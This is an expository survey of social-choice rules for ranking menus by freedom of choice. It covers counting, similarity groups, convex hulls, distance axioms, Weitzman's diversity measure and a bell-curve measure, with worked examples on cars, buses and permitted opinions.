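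Van Hees sides with Pattanaik and Xu. He accepts that preferences matter for the value of freedom, but holds that we do not need them to say what freedom is or how much of it a person has. On this view, the hopper's freedom may be worth less than the walker's without being smaller, and the defective car is no objection to a measure of how much freedom someone has. The train and the cars remain a problem for counting, because the traveller with more varied options seems to have more freedom even if we know nothing about anyone's tastes.

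### Carter's defence of counting

The philosopher Ian Carter thinks a careful count can solve this problem without a separate term for variety. He argues that if we describe actions finely enough, a more varied menu already contains more of them. Cote explains this view in detail but rejects it.

Carter starts from Steiner's ratio and asks what we should count as one action. A driver who moves an arm may also be putting it out of the window and signalling a turn. On Alvin Goldman's theory of action, these are three different actions because they have three different properties. There is no obvious limit to the ways to describe what someone does, so the count could go on forever. On Donald Davidson's theory, there is only one action, a movement of the body, with three descriptions. Carter adopts Davidson's theory. He also divides space and time into small cells, so that each person has only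 a finite number of possible movements.

Counting movements alone leaves out what people can bring about by moving. If one person can start an avalanche by clapping and another can't, the first seems to have more freedom, even though both can clap. Carter therefore gives each movement a weight that depends on how much space and time its foreseeable effects take up. Where the effects of two actions overlap, he counts the overlap only once, since firing a gun with the left hand and firing it with the right, for instance, may send a bullet along the same path.

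This rule makes the count reflect variety. Carter discusses an example from Norman Daniels, in which a choice between 21 brands of detergent does not seem to give a shopper much more freedom than a choice between 7, even though a plain count gives three times as many options. Washing clothes with one brand has nearly the same effects as washing them with another, so each extra brand adds very little on Carter's measure.

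The same reasoning applies to the cars. Suppose each journey, with its effects, takes up 100 cells. The blue car and the red car would use the same road, so their journeys share 90 cells, while the train and the red car share only 20. The total for {blue car, red car} is 100 + 100 − 90 = 110, and the total for {train, red car} is 100 + 100 − 20 = 180. The more varied menu ranks higher, as Pattanaik and Xu thought it should.

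But this makes counting work only for the cells. If the options are trains and cars again, {train} and {blue car} tie at 100, but adding the red car raises the total for {train} by 80 and the total for {blue car} by 10. That violates independence, the axiom that Pattanaik and Xu blamed. Cote also wonders why Carter needs to count actions at all. We could instead measure the whole region of space and time that a person could occupy or affect. This would need no cells, and no part of the region would count twice.

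Carter's measure deliberately ignores how good the options are, so it does not give Sen's answers in the other two cases. Walking home and hopping home cover almost the same ground, so the measure should rate them roughly equal. A car with a defective gearbox can have effects that a sound car would not, such as a breakdown on a particular stretch of road, so by this measure it probably adds a little freedom.

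### What counts as one option

A plain count depends heavily on when we treat two things a person could do as different options. Suppose the traveller can reach the destination by 40 road routes or one railway line.

| What distinguishes one option from another | {blue car, red car} | {train, red car} |
|---|---|---|
| Type of vehicle | 1 | 2 |
| Type of vehicle and colour | 2 | 2 |
| Type of vehicle, colour and route | 80 | 41 |
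| Type of vehicle and route | 40 | 41 |

The menu with the train wins, ties, loses badly or wins narrowly, depending on how the options are described. The third row shows that fine descriptions do not favour variety by themselves. Carter's measure favours variety because its rule about overlaps treats the blue car and the red car on the same route as nearly the same thing, which gives a result close to the last row's.

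The axioms do not determine which description is right. Cote explains that economists who use them may treat an option as an action, as an action together with its consequences, or as a proposition that a person can make true. They can also choose how much detail to include. To compare freedom of speech in two countries, we may want to know whether people can criticise the government rather than how many different sentences they could use to do it. Cote concedes that picking out the important features involves value judgements, but points out that the approach does not require this. Anyone who prefers Carter's way of individuating actions can use that instead.

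Some ways of describing options miss a loss of freedom. A person living under a totalitarian regime may be physically able to criticise the government, but not to criticise it and then carry on with a normal life. Similarly, the victim of an armed robbery can keep their money or their life, but not both. A list of single acts would still include criticising the government, living a normal life, keeping the money and staying alive. The loss shows up only if each option is a whole course of action, which is how Carter and, in later work, Pattanaik and Xu say we should understand options.

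The index in *Power and Freedom in Mechanisms* counts only the outcomes on a menu that differ in ways relevant to the person choosing. If the traveller does not care about colour, {blue car, red car} contains one relevant outcome and {train, red car} may contain two. This is still as simple as counting, but the result depends on first judging which differences are relevant. Pattanaik and Xu themselves later proposed grouping similar options together without relying on preferences.

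### Overlap and similarity

Cote's main objection to Carter is that overlap in space and time is a poor guide to similarity, because options can be very similar without overlapping much. In many Italian cities, Cote says, the only affordable restaurants serve pizza or pasta. Eating at one pizzeria hardly overlaps with eating at another across town, since the building, table and cutlery are all different. In a more cosmopolitan city, a Thai restaurant and a Korean restaurant may be next door. The two pizzerias overlap less than these two restaurants do, but a choice between the pizzerias offers less variety.

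Options can also overlap a great deal without being similar. Someone at a computer can watch a film, mark students' essays, play chess or read about the history of manufacturing. These activities use different skills and satisfy different interests, but the person's body stays in nearly the same place, and much of their direct physical effect is to flip bits inside the computer.

Carter has a partial answer to the computer example. Marking essays affects the students and playing chess does not, so the two activities may overlap much less once we include their later effects. The pizzerias are harder to explain, because there the problem is too little overlap, and including more effects won't add any. Carter could rightly say that access to many different buildings is a real freedom, but it is freedom of movement and does not explain why the cosmopolitan city seems to offer a diner more.

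Carter also argues against giving variety a role of its own. He thinks that freedom has non-specific value, meaning that we have reasons to want it beyond our reasons to want the freedom to do particular things. Money is similar, since people can want more of it before they know what they will buy. If a new option increased freedom only when the option was valuable, its value would already give us a good reason to provide it. The idea of overall freedom would then be redundant, as the philosopher Will Kymlicka had argued, and freedom as such would have no value. Carter therefore rejects measures of this kind, including those on which a new option increases freedom only if it differs significantly from the existing ones.

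Cote accepts the argument as it applies to value but sees a gap in the last step, because a measure of difference need not be a measure of value. For example, we could measure how dissimilar two options are by how likely a given person is to have a preference between them. If 70 per cent of travellers have a preference between the train and the blue car, and only 10 per cent have one between the red car and the blue car, the train differs more from the blue car than the red car does. We cannot infer from these figures whether trains are better than cars.

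In the gearbox case, almost everyone prefers the sound car to the defective one, so under this suggestion the two cars would count as very dissimilar, and the defective car would add a lot of variety. Cote can accept this because Cote thinks the quality of options affects the value of a person's freedom, not its amount. But anyone who agrees with Sen about the gearbox would need a further test of whether an option is worth having, such as whether a reasonable person could ever prefer it.

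Van Hees does not try to refute Carter and assumes that variety should play an independent role. He proves that counting reflects differences between options only if every option is equally unlike every other. To show this, he replaces independence with an axiom that uses distance, a number that measures how unlike two options are. If two menus offer equal freedom and we add the same option to both, the menu from which the new option is more distant should then offer more freedom, and the two should still tie only if the distances are equal. Under the counting rule, {train} and {blue car} tie, and they still tie after we add the red car to both. If the counting rule satisfies the new axiom, the red car must therefore be as distant from the blue car as it is from the train. The same argument works for any other options.

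## Treating similar options as one

A simple way to fix the counting rule is to count the blue car and the red car as one option. Pattanaik and Xu (2000), in *On diversity and freedom of choice*, do this with a rule that only requires knowing which pairs of options are alike. The rule sorts a menu into groups of similar options and counts the groups.

### Counting groups

A similarity relation is a yes-or-no judgement about pairs of options. Every option is like itself, and if x is like y, then y is like x. The relation need not be transitive, so x can be like y and y like z even though x is unlike z. A set of options is homogeneous if every two options in it are alike. A similarity-based partition divides a menu into homogeneous groups that do not overlap. Every menu has at least one such partition, because we can always put each option in a group of its own. Let s(A) be the smallest number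 of groups that any similarity-based partition of A contains. The rule is

A ≽ B if and only if s(A) ≥ s(B).

If all cars are alike and no car is like a train, the transport menus come out as follows.

| Menu | Smallest partition | Groups |
|---|---|---|
| {blue car} | {blue car} | 1 |
| {blue car, red car} | {blue car, red car} | 1 |
| {train, red car} | {train} and {red car} | 2 |
| {train, blue car, red car} | {train} and {blue car, red car} | 2 |

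Under this rule, a train and a car offer more freedom than any number of cars. It also matters less how finely we describe the options. In the earlier example, listing car journeys by colour and route turned two cars into 80 options, but if all those journeys are alike, they form one group. However, the red car adds nothing to the blue one, so the rule cannot represent the view that choosing a colour adds a little freedom.

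Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu (2002), in *Similarity of Options and the Measurement of Diversity*, give an example about political parties. One country has a centrist party and four right-wing parties with nearly the same platform, and another has a centrist party and four very similar left-wing parties. If right, centre and left are all unlike each other, voters in both countries have two groups of parties to choose from. A new left-wing party raises the number of groups to three in the first country but leaves it at two in the second. The counting rule, like any rule that satisfies independence, keeps two tied menus tied when the same new party joins both.

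Bossert and colleagues suggest basing similarity on objective judgement or social norms, for instance by comparing the parties' positions on tax, education, the environment and defence. The voters' own preferences don't affect which parties count as similar.

### The axioms

The rule follows from three axioms if the set of possible options is finite. One is the no-choice axiom, under which all one-option menus tie.

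Monotonicity now depends on similarity. Let A be a homogeneous menu and x an option that is not on it. If x is similar to every option in A, then A ∪ {x} ∼ A. If x is not similar to at least one option in A, then A ∪ {x} ≻ A. For example, if the only option on a menu is a car, adding a second car does not increase freedom, but adding a train does.

Composition consistency takes the place of independence. It weakens an axiom that Sen had proposed for freedom rankings, and it concerns what happens when we add a homogeneous group C to a menu A and a homogeneous group D to a menu B. C must share no options with A, and D must share none with B. If A ≽ B, C ≽ D and s(A ∪ C) > s(A), then

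A ∪ C ≽ B ∪ D,

and the conclusion is strict if A ≻ B.

The condition s(A ∪ C) > s(A) means that C must add a new group to A. Without it, the problem of the train and the cars would return: since {blue car} ∼ {train}, adding the red car to both would give {blue car, red car} ≽ {train, red car}. The condition blocks this step because the red car adds no group to {blue car}. It still allows {train, red car} ≽ {blue car, red car}, because the red car adds a group to {train}.

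### Why the axioms lead to counting groups

The proof resembles the one for the counting rule, with groups in place of single options.

All homogeneous menus tie. The no-choice axiom ranks all single-option menus equally, and we can build any homogeneous menu by starting with one of its options and adding the others one at a time. By monotonicity, none of these additions changes the menu's rank.

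Next, we show by induction that menus with the same number of groups tie. Suppose this holds for menus with n groups, and let A and B have n + 1 groups each. Take a smallest partition of each menu and set one group aside. The rest of each menu has exactly n groups, since otherwise the whole menu could be partitioned into fewer than n + 1. The remainders therefore tie, and so do the two groups set aside, because both are homogeneous. Putting each group back adds a group to its menu, so composition consistency gives A ≽ B. Swapping A and B in the argument gives B ≽ A.

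Finally, more groups mean more freedom. Monotonicity gives {a, b} ≻ {a} whenever a and b are unlike, so every menu with two groups ranks above every menu with one. The strict half of composition consistency extends this to three groups against two, four against three, and so on. Without the strict half, we could also count groups only up to a ceiling of two or more, much as Foster's weaker axioms allow us to count options only up to a ceiling.

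Oddly, composition consistency is stated in terms of s, the quantity the theorem is supposed to justify. Bossert and colleagues explain that the axiom should apply only where C is a "real" addition to diversity, and the smallest partition determines which additions are real. Someone who doubts that the smallest partition measures diversity has little reason to restrict the axiom in this way. The theorem clarifies what the rule involves, but it is unlikely to persuade anyone not already inclined to count groups.

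Lahiri (2001), in *On Diversity and Freedom of Choice*, characterises the same rule with a different set of axioms: the no-choice axiom, strong monotonicity and weak composition, the last two stated with respect to the similarity relation. Both characterisations use the no-choice axiom, so anyone who rejects it because of Sen's hopping case will reject both.

The rule does not handle Sen's cases well, because it does not depend on how good the options are. Walking home and hopping home still tie, and being beheaded at dawn counts as a new group. If the defective car counts as similar to the sound one, adding it to {sound car} does not increase freedom, as Sen thought, but {defective car} then also ties with {sound car, defective car}.

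### When similarity is not transitive

Similarity is seldom transitive. If it were, each menu would divide into groups, with every option similar to everything in its own group and to nothing outside it, and there would be only one smallest partition.

Suppose that buses leave at 9:00, 9:20 and 9:40, and that two departures are alike if they are at most 30 minutes apart. Call the buses x, y and z. Then x is like y and y is like z, but x is not like z. The three buses cannot form one group, and there are two ways to divide them into two groups:

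- {x, y} and {z}
- {x} and {y, z}

The 9:20 bus can go with either of the others. The rule does not have to decide between the two partitions, because it uses only the number of groups, and that is two in both. The full ranking is

{x, z} ∼ {x, y, z} ≻ {x} ∼ {y} ∼ {z} ∼ {x, y} ∼ {y, z}.

Nehring and Puppe say in *Diversity* that yes-or-no similarity will fail to be transitive "in almost all interesting cases". This is because small differences add up. If a bus leaves every 20 minutes all day, each bus is similar to the next, so transitivity would make the first bus similar to the last. Transitivity can also fail when people cannot perceive small differences. According to Aizpurua, Nieto and Uriarte, economists have studied this limitation since the 1930s, when Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen modelled a consumer whose indifference between goods was not transitive.

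The rule allows for this, but it can give strange results. Adding the 9:40 bus to {9:20} adds no freedom, because the two departures are alike. Adding it to {9:00, 9:20} does add freedom, because the three buses need two groups. The 9:40 bus therefore adds more to the larger menu, even though that menu contains the smaller one. Nehring and Puppe regard it as a fundamental intuition about diversity that the larger a set already is, the harder it should be for a new object to add to its diversity. The rule violates this because 20-minute gaps count for nothing until they add up to more than 30 minutes.

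### Finding the smallest partition

The rule is easy to apply to three buses but can be hard to apply to a large menu. If we draw each option as a point and join two points whenever the options are alike, a homogeneous group is a clique, meaning a set of points all joined to each other. s(A) is then the smallest number of cliques that cover every point. Computer scientists call the task of finding this number the minimum clique cover problem.

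We can also draw a line between every two options that are unlike, and colour the options so that no two joined by a line have the same colour. Each colour then marks a homogeneous group, so s(A) is the smallest number of colours needed. *On the Computational Complexity of Local and Global Covering Numbers* (2026) uses this equivalence to conclude that deciding whether k cliques are enough is NP-complete. Finding s(A) is therefore NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. No known method solves an NP-complete problem in a time that is always at most a polynomial in the size of the problem, and such a method for one of these problems would provide one for all of them.

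Checking every possible partition soon becomes impractical, since there are 115,975 ways to divide ten options into groups and more than 50 trillion ways to divide twenty. Grouping similar options as we come across them is quicker but can give the wrong number of groups. With buses at 9:00, 9:20, 9:40 and 10:00, pairing the 9:20 with the 9:40 first leads to three groups, because the 9:00 and the 10:00 are too far apart to go together. Pairing the first two buses and the last two gives two groups.

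For some large menus, it is easy to find the smallest number of groups. With bus departure times, we can group the earliest bus with every bus that leaves in the next 30 minutes, then repeat this with the remaining buses. This method always gives the smallest number. Hard cases arise when options differ in several ways at once, as careers do. This difficulty limits what we can do with the rule, but it is not evidence that the rule ranks menus wrongly.

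### A blue train, a red bus and a glass of red wine

If no two options are alike, every group contains a single option, so counting groups is the same as counting options, and the objections to plain counting apply again. Van Hees compares a menu of a blue train and a red bus with a menu of a blue train and a glass of red wine. If a train counts as unlike a bus, both menus have two groups and offer equal freedom, even though a train differs much less from a bus than from a glass of wine.

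If a train and a bus count as similar because both are public transport, the menu with the wine ranks higher, as it should, but the same problem arises in other cases.

| Menu | Groups if trains and buses are unlike | Groups if they are alike |
|---|---|---|
| {blue train, red train} | 1 | 1 |
| {blue train, red bus} | 2 | 1 |
| {blue train, red wine} | 2 | 2 |

If trains and buses count as alike, the rule ranks a train and a bus as offering no more freedom than two trains of different colours. The three menus show three degrees of difference, but a yes-or-no relation can represent only two, so the rule must treat two of the menus as equal whether or not trains and buses count as alike.

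Bervoets and Gravel (2006), in *Appraising Diversity with an Ordinal Notion of Similarity*, call this "zero-one" notion of similarity "rather crude", though they think the result is very interesting as a first step. But the rule has the advantage of requiring only simple judgements of similarity. People who could never agree on how much a train differs from a bus may still agree that two cars of the same model are alike.

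### Where to draw the line

There is often no obvious point at which two options stop being alike, and the choice of threshold can determine which menu ranks higher. Suppose one traveller can take a bus at 9:00, 9:20 or 9:40, and another can take one at 9:00 or 10:30. If buses count as alike only when they leave within ten minutes of each other, the first traveller has three distinct options and the second has two. If they count as alike when they leave within an hour of each other, the first traveller has only one and the second still has two.

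| Departures are alike if they are at most | Groups in {9:00, 9:20, 9:40} | Groups in {9:00, 10:30} | Who has more freedom |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes apart | 3 | 2 | The traveller with three buses |
| 30 minutes apart | 2 | 2 | Neither |
| 45 minutes apart | 1 | 2 | The traveller with two buses |
| 90 minutes apart | 1 | 1 | Neither |

The timetable is the same in every row, so it gives no reason to choose one row over another. The axioms don't either, because the theorem takes the similarity relation as given and applies to all four rows. Depending on the threshold, the rule can give anything from plain counting, when no two departures are alike, to total indifference between menus, when all departures are alike. Choosing the threshold requires a judgement from outside the rule.

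In practice, we might set the threshold according to the purpose of the choice. For someone going to a shop that is open all day, 45 minutes may make no difference, while for someone with a train to catch, 15 minutes may matter a great deal. But then how much freedom the menu offers depends on what the traveller wants to do. Pattanaik and Xu's rule was attractive partly because it seemed to handle variety without using information about what the person choosing wants to do.

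We could instead rank one menu above another only if it has at least as many groups at every threshold and more at some. The train and the wine then rank above the train and the bus, and the two travellers' menus are not ranked against each other. This gives a quasi-ordering instead of an ordering, which seems reasonable when the answer depends so much on the threshold. But it requires us to know which pairs of options differ more than others, and once we know that, we may not need to group options at all.

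## Measuring how far apart the options are

If we can say that a train differs less from a bus than from a glass of wine, we can try to rank menus by how far apart their options are. Let d(x, y) be the distance between options x and y. It is zero between an option and itself, positive between different options, and the same in both directions. A menu with ten options has 45 distances between pairs, and a freedom ranking has to combine them. The simplest rules use only the options at the edges.

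### Rules that use only the extremes

In *Freedom of choice*, Klemisch-Ahlert (1993) treats each option as a point in space, described by a list of numbers such as the quantities of different goods in a bundle. A menu's convex hull is the smallest region that contains all its options and the straight line between any two points in the region. The hull of two options is a line segment, and the hull of three is usually a triangle. Under the hull rule, menu A offers at least as much freedom as menu B if we can shift B around, reflecting it if necessary, so that its hull fits inside A's.

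Three axioms lead to this rule. Shifting a whole menu in any direction leaves its freedom unchanged, and so does reflecting it. Adding an option increases freedom if the option lies outside the menu's hull, and makes no difference if it lies inside. The no-choice axiom follows from the axiom about shifting, because we can shift any single option onto any other.

The proof starts by removing every option that is not a corner of the hull, which does not change how much freedom a menu offers. If B's hull matches A's after we move it, the two menus have the same corners, so they tie. If B's hull fits inside A's without filling it, at least one corner of A lies outside B's hull. Adding that corner to B increases freedom, and adding the rest of A cannot reduce it. The enlarged menu has the same hull as A, so it ties with A, and A therefore offers more freedom than B.

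The rule leaves many pairs of menus unranked. If one menu contains jobs that differ only in pay and another contains jobs that differ only in hours, neither hull fits inside the other, however large the differences in pay. We could rank them if we could rotate menus, but Klemisch-Ahlert rules this out because one dimension may matter more for freedom than another. Unlike a ranking by volume, the hull rule ranks two options above one, even though the hull of two options has no volume.

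In *On Measuring Freedom*, Rosenbaum (2000) also understands freedom as the range of actions open to a person. As van Hees describes the proposal, a menu's freedom depends on the greatest distance between any two of its options. This rule ranks every pair of menus. If all the options lie on a line, it agrees with the hull rule, because each menu's hull is then a segment as long as that greatest distance.

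Bervoets and Gravel apply the same idea without measuring distances. They think most biologists would agree that a chimpanzee differs more from a bee than a trout does from a salmon, but would not agree that it differs exactly twice as much. Their rule uses only a ranking of pairs from most to least dissimilar. One menu is at least as diverse as another if its most dissimilar pair is at least as dissimilar as the other's.

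Two of the axioms behind this rule are mild. Menus with at most two options rank by how dissimilar their options are, and adding options never reduces diversity. The third axiom concerns three groups of options, B, C and D, that have no options in common. If a menu A is at least as diverse as every two of the groups combined, it must be at least as diverse as all three combined. The same holds with "more diverse" in place of "at least as diverse".

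The third axiom prevents moderate differences from adding up. Bervoets and Gravel compare their rule with one that adds up the distances between all pairs. In their example, w and z are 7 apart, w and y are 5 apart, and x is 3 from both w and y. Under the additive rule, {w, z} scores 7, more than any pair from {w, x, y}, but {w, x, y} itself scores 5 + 3 + 3 = 11. Anyone who thinks three fairly different options can offer more variety than two very different ones should reject the axiom.

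In another of their examples, a person can travel on foot, by bike, by car or by train, and walking and taking the train are the most dissimilar pair. Under the rule, {foot, train} is then as diverse as all four options together. Bervoets and Gravel find this counterintuitive and consider a lexicographic refinement, which compares the most dissimilar pair on each menu, then the second most dissimilar pair if those tie, and so on. All four options together now rank above {foot, train}. But {foot, train} still ranks above {bike, car, train}, and would however many options we added to the second menu, as long as no pair on it was as dissimilar as walking and taking the train. Bervoets and Gravel describe this as giving the two most dissimilar options a "veto-power".

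### Permitted opinions on a line

Van Hees tests these rules on freedom of speech. Suppose political opinions run from 0 on the far left to 10 on the far right, and one country permits only the two extremes while another permits all eleven opinions. The greatest distance is 10 in both countries and the hulls are the same, so the two countries have equal freedom of speech under both rules. Van Hees finds this odd, and reports that Rosenbaum accepts that such cases are a problem and may require a measure that also counts the options.

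Klemisch-Ahlert accepts the result. She holds that the extreme opinions people may express are "the main factors that determine this kind of freedom", and that also permitting moderate ones does not increase it.

A more general argument for using hulls gives this view some support. If a person chooses repeatedly from the same menu, the average of their choices can fall between the options. Someone who can buy either ten apples or ten pears each week can average five of each a week over a year. The average choice in a group of people can also fall between the options, as can the expected result if one person chooses by lottery. In this sense, the options inside the hull are already available.

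This argument works better for apples than for opinions. Klemisch-Ahlert concedes that it considers only the totals, so each separate decision loses some of its importance, but with speech, people care about the separate decisions. A person who defends the far left on Monday and the far right on Tuesday has not expressed a moderate view on either day.

Van Hees answers with a more realistic comparison. Many Western countries permit every opinion except those on the extreme right. If such a country permits opinions 0 to 9, its greatest distance is 9, so by this measure it has less freedom of speech than a country that permits only 0 and 10. This is much harder to accept than a tie. Even if a government that tolerates both extremes would almost certainly tolerate everything in between, that only makes the extremes good evidence of which other opinions are permitted. We would still need a way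 to measure the freedom that the whole set offers.

Klemisch-Ahlert also combines the hull rule with counting in three ways, without preferring any of them. The first compares hulls and uses the number of options to break ties, and the second does the reverse. Under the third, more cautious rule, A offers at least as much freedom as B only if it does so by both criteria.

| Rule | All eleven opinions or {0, 10} | {0, …, 9} or {0, 10} |
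|---|---|---|
| Hull or greatest distance | Equal | {0, 10} offers more |
| Lexicographic refinement | All eleven offer more | {0, 10} offers more |
| Hull first, then number | All eleven offer more | {0, 10} offers more |
| Number first, then hull | All eleven offer more | {0, …, 9} offers more |
| Both criteria must agree | All eleven offer more | Not ranked |

Comparing the number of options first gives the expected answer in both columns, but it also ranks three cars of different colours above a car and a train. None of the three combinations depends on where options lie inside the hull. The menus {0, 5, 10} and {0, 0.1, 10} have the same hull and the same number of options, so all three combinations rank them as equal, even though hardly anyone could distinguish the opinion 0.1 from 0. The lexicographic refinement does worse, because it ranks the menu with the near-copy, where the second-greatest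 distance is 9.9, above the menu with the centrist, where it is 5.

### Van Hees's impossibility theorem

Van Hees does not start from a rule. He starts from the distance-based axiom that he used against the counting rule, called restricted independence. Write D(A, x) for the distance between a menu A and an option x that is not on it. Restricted independence says that for all menus A and B, and any x on neither of them:

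- if A ∼ B, then A ∪ {x} ≽ B ∪ {x} if and only if D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x);
- if A ≻ B and D(A, x) ≥ D(B, x), then A ∪ {x} ≻ B ∪ {x}.

Under the first part, the train and the red car together offer more freedom than the two cars, as expected, because the red car is further from the train than from the blue car. Under the second part, if one menu offers more freedom than another, it still does after the same option is added to both, provided that option is at least as far from the first menu as from the second.

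We still have to define the distance between an option and a whole menu. The most familiar definition is the distance to the nearest option on the menu. Under this definition, restricted independence and the no-choice axiom contradict each other once there are four evenly spaced options on a line. Van Hees's example is holidays in Greece that last one, two, three or four weeks, which we will call 1, 2, 3 and 4.

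If we add option 3 first and then option 2:

- The no-choice axiom gives {1} ∼ {4}.
- Option 3 is two steps from 1 and one step from 4, so {1, 3} ≻ {3, 4}.
- Option 2 is one step from the nearest option on each of these menus, so {1, 2, 3} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.

If we add option 2 first and then option 3:

- Again, {1} ∼ {4}.
- Option 2 is two steps from 4 and one step from 1, so {2, 4} ≻ {1, 2}.
- Option 3 is one step from the nearest option on each of these menus, so {2, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 3}.

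Each menu would have to offer more freedom than the other. The proof does not require the ranking to be transitive or to cover every pair.

The problem arises in the last step of each sequence. Adding option 2 to {1, 3} fills a gap between two options, while adding it to {3, 4} extends the range. The nearest option is one step away in both cases, so the axiom treats the two additions alike. As van Hees puts it, using only the nearest distance discards all information about the other options on the menu.

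Since the proof begins with the no-choice axiom, a follower of Sen might hope to escape by rejecting it. This does not help much, because van Hees derives another contradiction without it. Suppose we can add either x or y to the same menu. A natural requirement, which he calls weak restricted composition, is that adding the more distant option gives more freedom, and that the results tie if the distances are equal. With nearest distances, this has the following consequences:

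- Options 2 and 3 are equally far from {1, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {1, 3, 4}.
- Option 1 is further from {3, 4} than option 2 is, so {1, 3, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}.
- Options 1 and 3 are equally far from {2, 4}, so {1, 2, 4} ∼ {2, 3, 4}.

The first two lines and transitivity give {1, 2, 4} ≻ {2, 3, 4}, which contradicts the third.

### Other ways to measure distance from a menu

Using the farthest option instead of the nearest leads to the same kind of contradiction. We start with {2} ∼ {3}. Adding 1 and then 4 gives {1, 3, 4} ≻ {1, 2, 4}, while adding 4 and then 1 gives the reverse. In each sequence, the second option added is three steps from the farthest option on both menus, so adding it preserves the order produced by the first addition.

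Van Hees then tries several other definitions, some of which philosophers of science had used to measure how far a theory is from the truth. A weighted average of the nearest and farthest distances fails on five evenly spaced options, but proving this requires a stronger axiom, restricted composition, which also covers cases where different options are added to the two menus.

Using the distances to all the options on the menu is more promising. We can rank menus by the sum of the distances between all their pairs of options. Adding x to A then raises the total by D(A, x), the sum of the distances from x to every option in A. This ranking satisfies the no-choice axiom, restricted independence and both of van Hees's composition axioms. The objection is that, under it, a near-copy of an option already on the menu can add more freedom than a clearly different option. Adding the centrist opinion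 5 to {1, 9} raises the total by 4 + 4 = 8, but adding 0.9, which is almost the same opinion as 1, raises it by 0.1 + 8.1 = 8.2.

To exclude this, van Hees proposes an axiom of insensitivity to small differences, which uses a small threshold and a larger one. Adding an option whose distance from everything on the menu is at least the larger threshold must increase freedom at least as much as adding one within the small threshold of something on the menu. If the thresholds are 0.1 and 4, adding 5 to {1, 9} must give at least as much freedom as adding 0.9. This contradicts weak restricted composition if we measure an option's distance from the menu by the sum of its distances to the options on it, which is 8 for 5 and 8.2 for 0.9. Using the average leads to the same contradiction, since 8.2/2 is more than 8/2.

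| Distance from an option to a menu | Axioms that conflict | Where the conflict arises |
|---|---|---|
| To the nearest option | No-choice and restricted independence | Four evenly spaced options |
| To the farthest option | No-choice and restricted independence | Four evenly spaced options |
| Weighted average of nearest and farthest | No-choice and restricted composition | Five evenly spaced options |
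| Average or sum over all options | Weak restricted composition and insensitivity to small differences | Three widely and evenly spaced options, and a near-copy of one at the end |
| Weighted total of the nearest distance and the sum | Weak restricted composition and insensitivity to small differences | A longer row of widely spaced options, and a near-copy of one at the end |

The last definition fails because the sum grows much faster than the nearest distance as the menu gets larger. Weighting the nearest distance more heavily can penalise near-copies on a small menu, but the sum outweighs that distance on a large enough menu.

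These results leave open whether distance can be useful for ranking menus, and van Hees does not claim otherwise. The hull and greatest-distance rules violate restricted independence because they give no credit for options between the extremes. Adding up all the distances satisfies restricted independence but violates insensitivity to small differences. Nehring and Puppe instead derive distances from the options' attributes. One can also keep distances but weaken the assumption that a new option's contribution depends only on its distance from the menu.

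### Adding up nearest distances

In 1992, the economist Martin Weitzman proposed measuring a menu's diversity by building it up one option at a time and adding together each new option's distance from its nearest neighbour. The total can depend on the order. If three options are at distances p ≤ q ≤ r from each other, starting with the two that are furthest apart gives r + p, while starting with either of the other pairs gives q + p. The order makes no difference if the two greatest distances among every three options are equal, as they are when the options are living species on a family tree and distance is the time since two of them had a common ancestor. When the order does matter, Weitzman uses the highest total. A single option has V({x}) = 0, and V(A) for a larger menu is the highest value of V(A − {a}) + D(A − {a}, a) for any option a in A, where D is the distance to the nearest option.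 *The Measurement of Diversity* (Bossert, Pattanaik and Xu, 2001) gives a procedure for calculating such a total, which repeatedly removes the option closest to its nearest neighbour, breaking ties by the next-nearest, and adds up those nearest-neighbour distances. If distances of every size are available, ranking menus by this total follows from three axioms. First, two-option menus rank by distance. Second, a three-option menu with shortest distance p and longest distance r ties with a two-option menu whose options are r + p apart. Third, adding an option to each of two menus leaves their ranking unchanged if both new options are equally far from their menus and each would be the first that the procedure removes.

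The last axiom is weak enough to avoid van Hees's contradiction. If we add option 2 to {1, 3}, the procedure removes it first, because it has a neighbour one step away on each side. If we add option 2 to {3, 4}, the procedure removes option 3 first. The axiom therefore does not apply, and {1, 2, 3} and {2, 3, 4} can tie, as they should, with a total of 3 each. The contradiction does not arise when distances come from a family tree, because such a tree cannot contain even three options equally spaced on a line. Ranking menus by Weitzman's total then satisfies restricted independence in full.

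Bossert and colleagues also state that their procedure always gives the same total as Weitzman's definition. This is true for menus of up to three options, but not for every menu of four. Suppose the distances between w, x, y and z are as follows.

| Pair | w, x | w, y | x, y | y, z | x, z | w, z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance | 2 | 6 | 7 | 18 | 20 | 22 |

The procedure removes w and records 2, then removes y and records 7. This leaves x and z, which are 20 apart, for a total of 29. Removing x and then y would record 2 and 6 and leave w and z, which are 22 apart. The total would then be 30, which is Weitzman's value. The axioms therefore justify the procedure, and they justify Weitzman's measure only where it gives the same result.

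Weitzman's measure does well on the earlier cases. For the opinions 0 to 9, starting with 0 and 9 and then adding 4 already gives 9 + 4 = 13, so the country that bans only the extreme right ranks above the country that permits only the two extremes, which scores 10. Near-copies add little, so {0, 0.1, 10} scores 10.1, while {0, 5, 10} scores 15. A drawback is that a single remote option can add any amount to the score. All eleven opinions together score 25, so two opinions 26 apart would outrank them. The measure also needs more information than a ranking of pairs, since it adds distances together. Bossert and colleagues assume that it is meaningful to say that one distance is twice another, but Bervoets and Gravel doubt that biologists could agree on judgements of this kind.

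### Measuring the space that the options cover

Cote proposes a measure that limits how much any one option can add. We first place the options as points in a space, so that the straight-line distance between two points equals the dissimilarity between the options. Over each point we put a bell curve, whose height at distance t is e^(−t²). Where the curves overlap, we keep only the highest. The diversity of the menu is the total volume underneath:

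D(A) = ∫ max(g₁, …, gₖ),

where g₁, …, gₖ are the bell curves over the k options in A, and D now stands for the diversity of a whole menu. Cote compares this to an elastic sheet stretched over pegs. More pegs lift more of the sheet, and so does moving them apart.

If the options lie on a line, the calculation is simple. Dividing by the value for a single option, the score is

1 + the sum of erf(gap/2) over all gaps between neighbouring options.

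The error function, erf, is 0 when the gap is 0 and approaches 1 as the gap grows. The score ranges from 1, when all the options are nearly identical, to the number of options, when they are very far apart. So it works like a count in which similar options count for less than one each. The holidays in Greece score as follows.

| Menu | Score |
|---|---|
| {1} | 1.00 |
| {3, 4} | 1.52 |
| {1, 3} | 1.84 |
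| {1, 4} | 1.97 |
| {1, 2, 3} or {2, 3, 4} | 2.04 |
| {1, 2, 3, 4} | 2.56 |

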